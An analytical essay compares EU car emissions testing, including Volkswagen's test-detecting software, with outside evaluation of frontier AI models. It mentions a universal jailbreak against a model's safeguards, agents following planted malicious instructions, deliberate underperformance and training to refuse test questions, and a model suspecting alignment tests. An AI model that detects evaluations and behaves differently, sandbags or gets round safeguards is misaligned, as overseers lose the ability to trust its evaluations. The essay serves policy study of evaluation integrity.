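Public bodies wrote the official emissions test that European carmakers had to run. Until 2017 a new car's official CO₂ figure came from the New European Driving Cycle, about 20 minutes of gentle driving on rollers in a laboratory. In 2009 the EU adopted CO₂ limits based on the results, which gave carmakers a strong reason to do well on the test.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares official figures with the fuel use that drivers record on a German website. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO₂ on the road than in the laboratory. For cars registered in 2016 the gap was about 37%, so a car rated at 100 grams per kilometre emitted about 137 on the road. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, gives somewhat higher figures and estimates that laboratory emissions fell by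 31% after 2000 while road emissions fell by 10%.

Carmakers could widen the gap without falsifying a measurement. The rules let them pump up the tyres, tape over the seams between body panels, start with a full battery and test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range. They could then declare a CO₂ figure up to 4% below the measured one. Regulators set the driving cycle, but the carmaker still controlled the car's preparation, as an AI developer controls elicitation when it runs someone else's questions.

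In 2017 the EU began to replace the old test cycle with a longer, faster one and to tighten the rules on preparation. The gap dropped to about 8% for cars registered in 2018. For 2021 to 2023, data from the German website suggest a gap of 11% to 12%, whereas fuel meters inside the cars show a rise from 18% to 19%. The new test is clearly better than the old one, but it hasn't made engines much cleaner. Excluding zero-emission cars, official CO₂ emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 1%.

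A test can mislead even if nobody games it, as happened with plug-in hybrids. Their official CO2 figures rely on an assumption about how much of the time people drive on electricity, which was far too high. By 2023 these cars emitted about five times their official figures on the road. A further correction is due in 2027, though newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) mentions a draft proposal to suspend later corrections.

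Road tests worked much better, though for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected a laboratory test. Other makers' diesels also did badly outside the laboratory. Measurements published in 2014 had found that modern diesels emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. From September 2017 new models also had to pass a test in ordinary traffic, with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. Although the law at first let them emit about twice the laboratory limit in this test, the diesels designed for it emit far less than their predecessors, and many stay within the laboratory limit. A carmaker can tune an engine for one fixed cycle much more easily than for any trip the tester might choose.

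For CO₂, the EU has added a check but no penalty yet. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the European Environment Agency has data from 9.9 million vehicles. The European Commission must assess a scheme that would adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 if the gap between test and real-world emissions grows. Checks on cars in use seem to help in the United States, where a researcher in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) credits them for a smaller gap.

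European officials left a weak test in place for years after its results began to matter, and for most of that time they had no routine measurement of real driving to compare it with. This doesn't show that carmakers would have written a better test.

### Outside tests of AI models

Outside authors already write some of the tests given to leading AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the token limit on these tests from 10 million to 100 million improved a model's performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If a developer had stopped testing at 10 million tokens, its results would have made the model look much safer.

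The institute also looked for ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that worked on every malicious request it tried. OpenAI had supplied those requests and so chose which ones counted as dangerous. A government tester's results can therefore still depend partly on the developer's choices.

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a report comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 tests. Some of the tests were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies, which is close to the contractor route. It found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted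 in their work. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models because anyone can download them, but it would have needed the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

SecureBio's virology test, whose questions came from practising virologists, is probably the clearest case of an outside test that developers use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists it among the independent evaluations of GPT-5, for which OpenAI gave biology testers versions of the model with and without safeguards. People outside OpenAI chose the questions, but OpenAI still made most of the seven choices in an evaluation when it ran the test itself on later models.

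### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. When Epoch released the test in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a *holdout set* of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would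 not see.

In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. In December OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap between the scores doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the test. But readers of the December score couldn't rule that out, and they had assumed they didn't need to because the test had an outside author.

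FrontierMath measures a skill that developers like to advertise, so the temptation was to score high. A developer with early access to a test for dangerous abilities could instead lower its model's score by training it to refuse those particular questions.

### What OpenAI asks of outside tests

OpenAI's playbook sets out what the company considers a valid outside test. According to the playbook, evaluators should say whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or attacking safeguards, because each needs a different setup. To measure best performance, they should use the strongest credible *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound. Evaluators should also check for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate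 underperformance.

Most of this advice would make OpenAI's models look more dangerous in a test for dangerous abilities, which counts in its favour. OpenAI also asks testers of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. That is sensible, since customers use Codex, and the British institute used it to build its attack on GPT-5.5.

However, a developer could also use the list to dismiss an inconvenient result, because almost any outside test has a few broken tasks or an imperfect harness. The playbook correctly warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate the danger, but it doesn't specify who decides when a budget is too large. If the developer decides, it regains some of the control that outside authorship removed.

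### Whether outsiders have the expertise and access

The Frontier Model Forum says that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology "remain scarce". Testing can also require infrastructure that few organisations outside the big companies have. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous they might become if an attacker retrained them. Testing this required such infrastructure, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. It changed some of those methods in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others.

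This objection is weaker for question sets, since SecureBio's virologists didn't need access to a model to write hard virology questions. It is much stronger for tests that involve repeated work on one model or draw on a company's own research.

For tests that need the developer's cooperation, the best design is probably for an outsider to write the tasks and the scoring rule, and for the developer to supply a version of the model without safeguards, its best harness and the computing power. Developers have done parts of this voluntarily. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes could negotiate access for outside test writers, who would then depend less on the developer's goodwill.

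Government institutes haven't yet done much to train new test authors. In July 2026 they agreed on *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises outside evaluators on choosing and running existing tests, but expressly leaves out how to build new ones.

### Tests that go stale or leak

A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. METR left out the others for several reasons, including that some were no longer available. Replacing tasks therefore makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, although most of the new estimates fell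 within the old margins of error.

A test also loses value if its answers get into training data. The usual remedy is to hide some of the tasks, as Epoch does with its holdout set and METR does with its private tasks. A small hidden set can detect only severe leaks, though. If a model scores about 25% on 250 problems that the developer has seen and on 50 that it hasn't, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two scores. Training on the known problems could therefore add ten points without anyone being able to tell.

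Hidden questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer every question. OpenAI has offered some outside testers an arrangement under which it keeps none of the data, which protects the test if the company honours it. A test author who can't rely on such an arrangement has to treat each question as no longer secret after using it on a developer's model, and write new ones for the next model.

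Keeping tests secret or rotating them doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control version. Car regulators responded to cheating by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. The AI equivalent would be to study how models behave in ordinary use, but developers hold most of the records of that use, and tests for whether a model can help build a weapon should happen before it is in real use.

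### Secret tests and the right to object

A developer can't challenge a faulty question it has never seen, so flaws like those OpenAI found in two of its own biology tests might last much longer in a regulator's secret test.

Even a few bad questions can change the result when a model's score is near a threshold. Suppose the alarm is set at 80% of 60 questions, or 48 correct answers, and three questions have wrong answer keys. A model that answers 50 questions correctly could score 47 and not trigger the alarm. Wrong keys usually make a dangerous model look safer, so the public has as much reason as the developer to want them found.

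A test's author can publish its error rate without publishing the test. Epoch, for example, had other mathematicians review a sample of FrontierMath problems and reported that about one in 20 needed correcting. The share of dangerous models that a test would wrongly rate as safe matters more to a regulator, but no test for catastrophic abilities seems to have a published figure for this.

Evaluators can also publish some details of a test and withhold others. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators should state their purpose and methods in full, and withhold only details such as weapons-related questions or ways around safeguards. A developer could then contest the method, but not individual questions that were withheld. To make those questions open to challenge, a regulator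 could let a neutral expert examine disputed ones in confidence, as STREAM allows for dangerous details, and publish old ones once they are harmless and out of use. A formal appeal against a secret government test of an AI model would be new.

### A new agenda setter

If one institute wrote the tests instead of developers, that institute would also decide which dangers count. When the American institute CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, it measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may be accurate, but a Chinese institute would have chosen different ones.

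Even an outside author with no national or commercial interest may have blind spots. The network's guide warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that a government institute that writes all the tests would become a "single point of failure" if it lost its budget.

Several test writers would be safer than one. If three worked independently, and each one's test missed a real danger one time in five, all three would miss it less than one time in 100. But if each test raised a false alarm one time in ten, at least one would raise a false alarm 27% of the time, so the regulator would need a rule for disagreements. The writers would also need to make different assumptions. If all three assume that novices lack laboratory skill, all three tests will fail if attackers' real difficulty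 is getting materials.

Anthropic and OpenAI already use tests from several authors, but each company picks the authors and can drop a test it no longer wants. If a regulator had the right to add one test of its own, the developer would no longer control the whole set, even if it wrote all the other tests. In the bargaining model, this right is a limited power to amend. Using it would take the regulator much less work than writing the whole set, and developers would have to prepare for a test they couldn't predict.

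European car regulators used their power to impose tests that manufacturers hadn't chosen when they added the road test for nitrogen oxides. The European Commission has a similar new power to evaluate AI models, but it hasn't yet published a case in which it required a test of a leading developer's model that the developer hadn't chosen.
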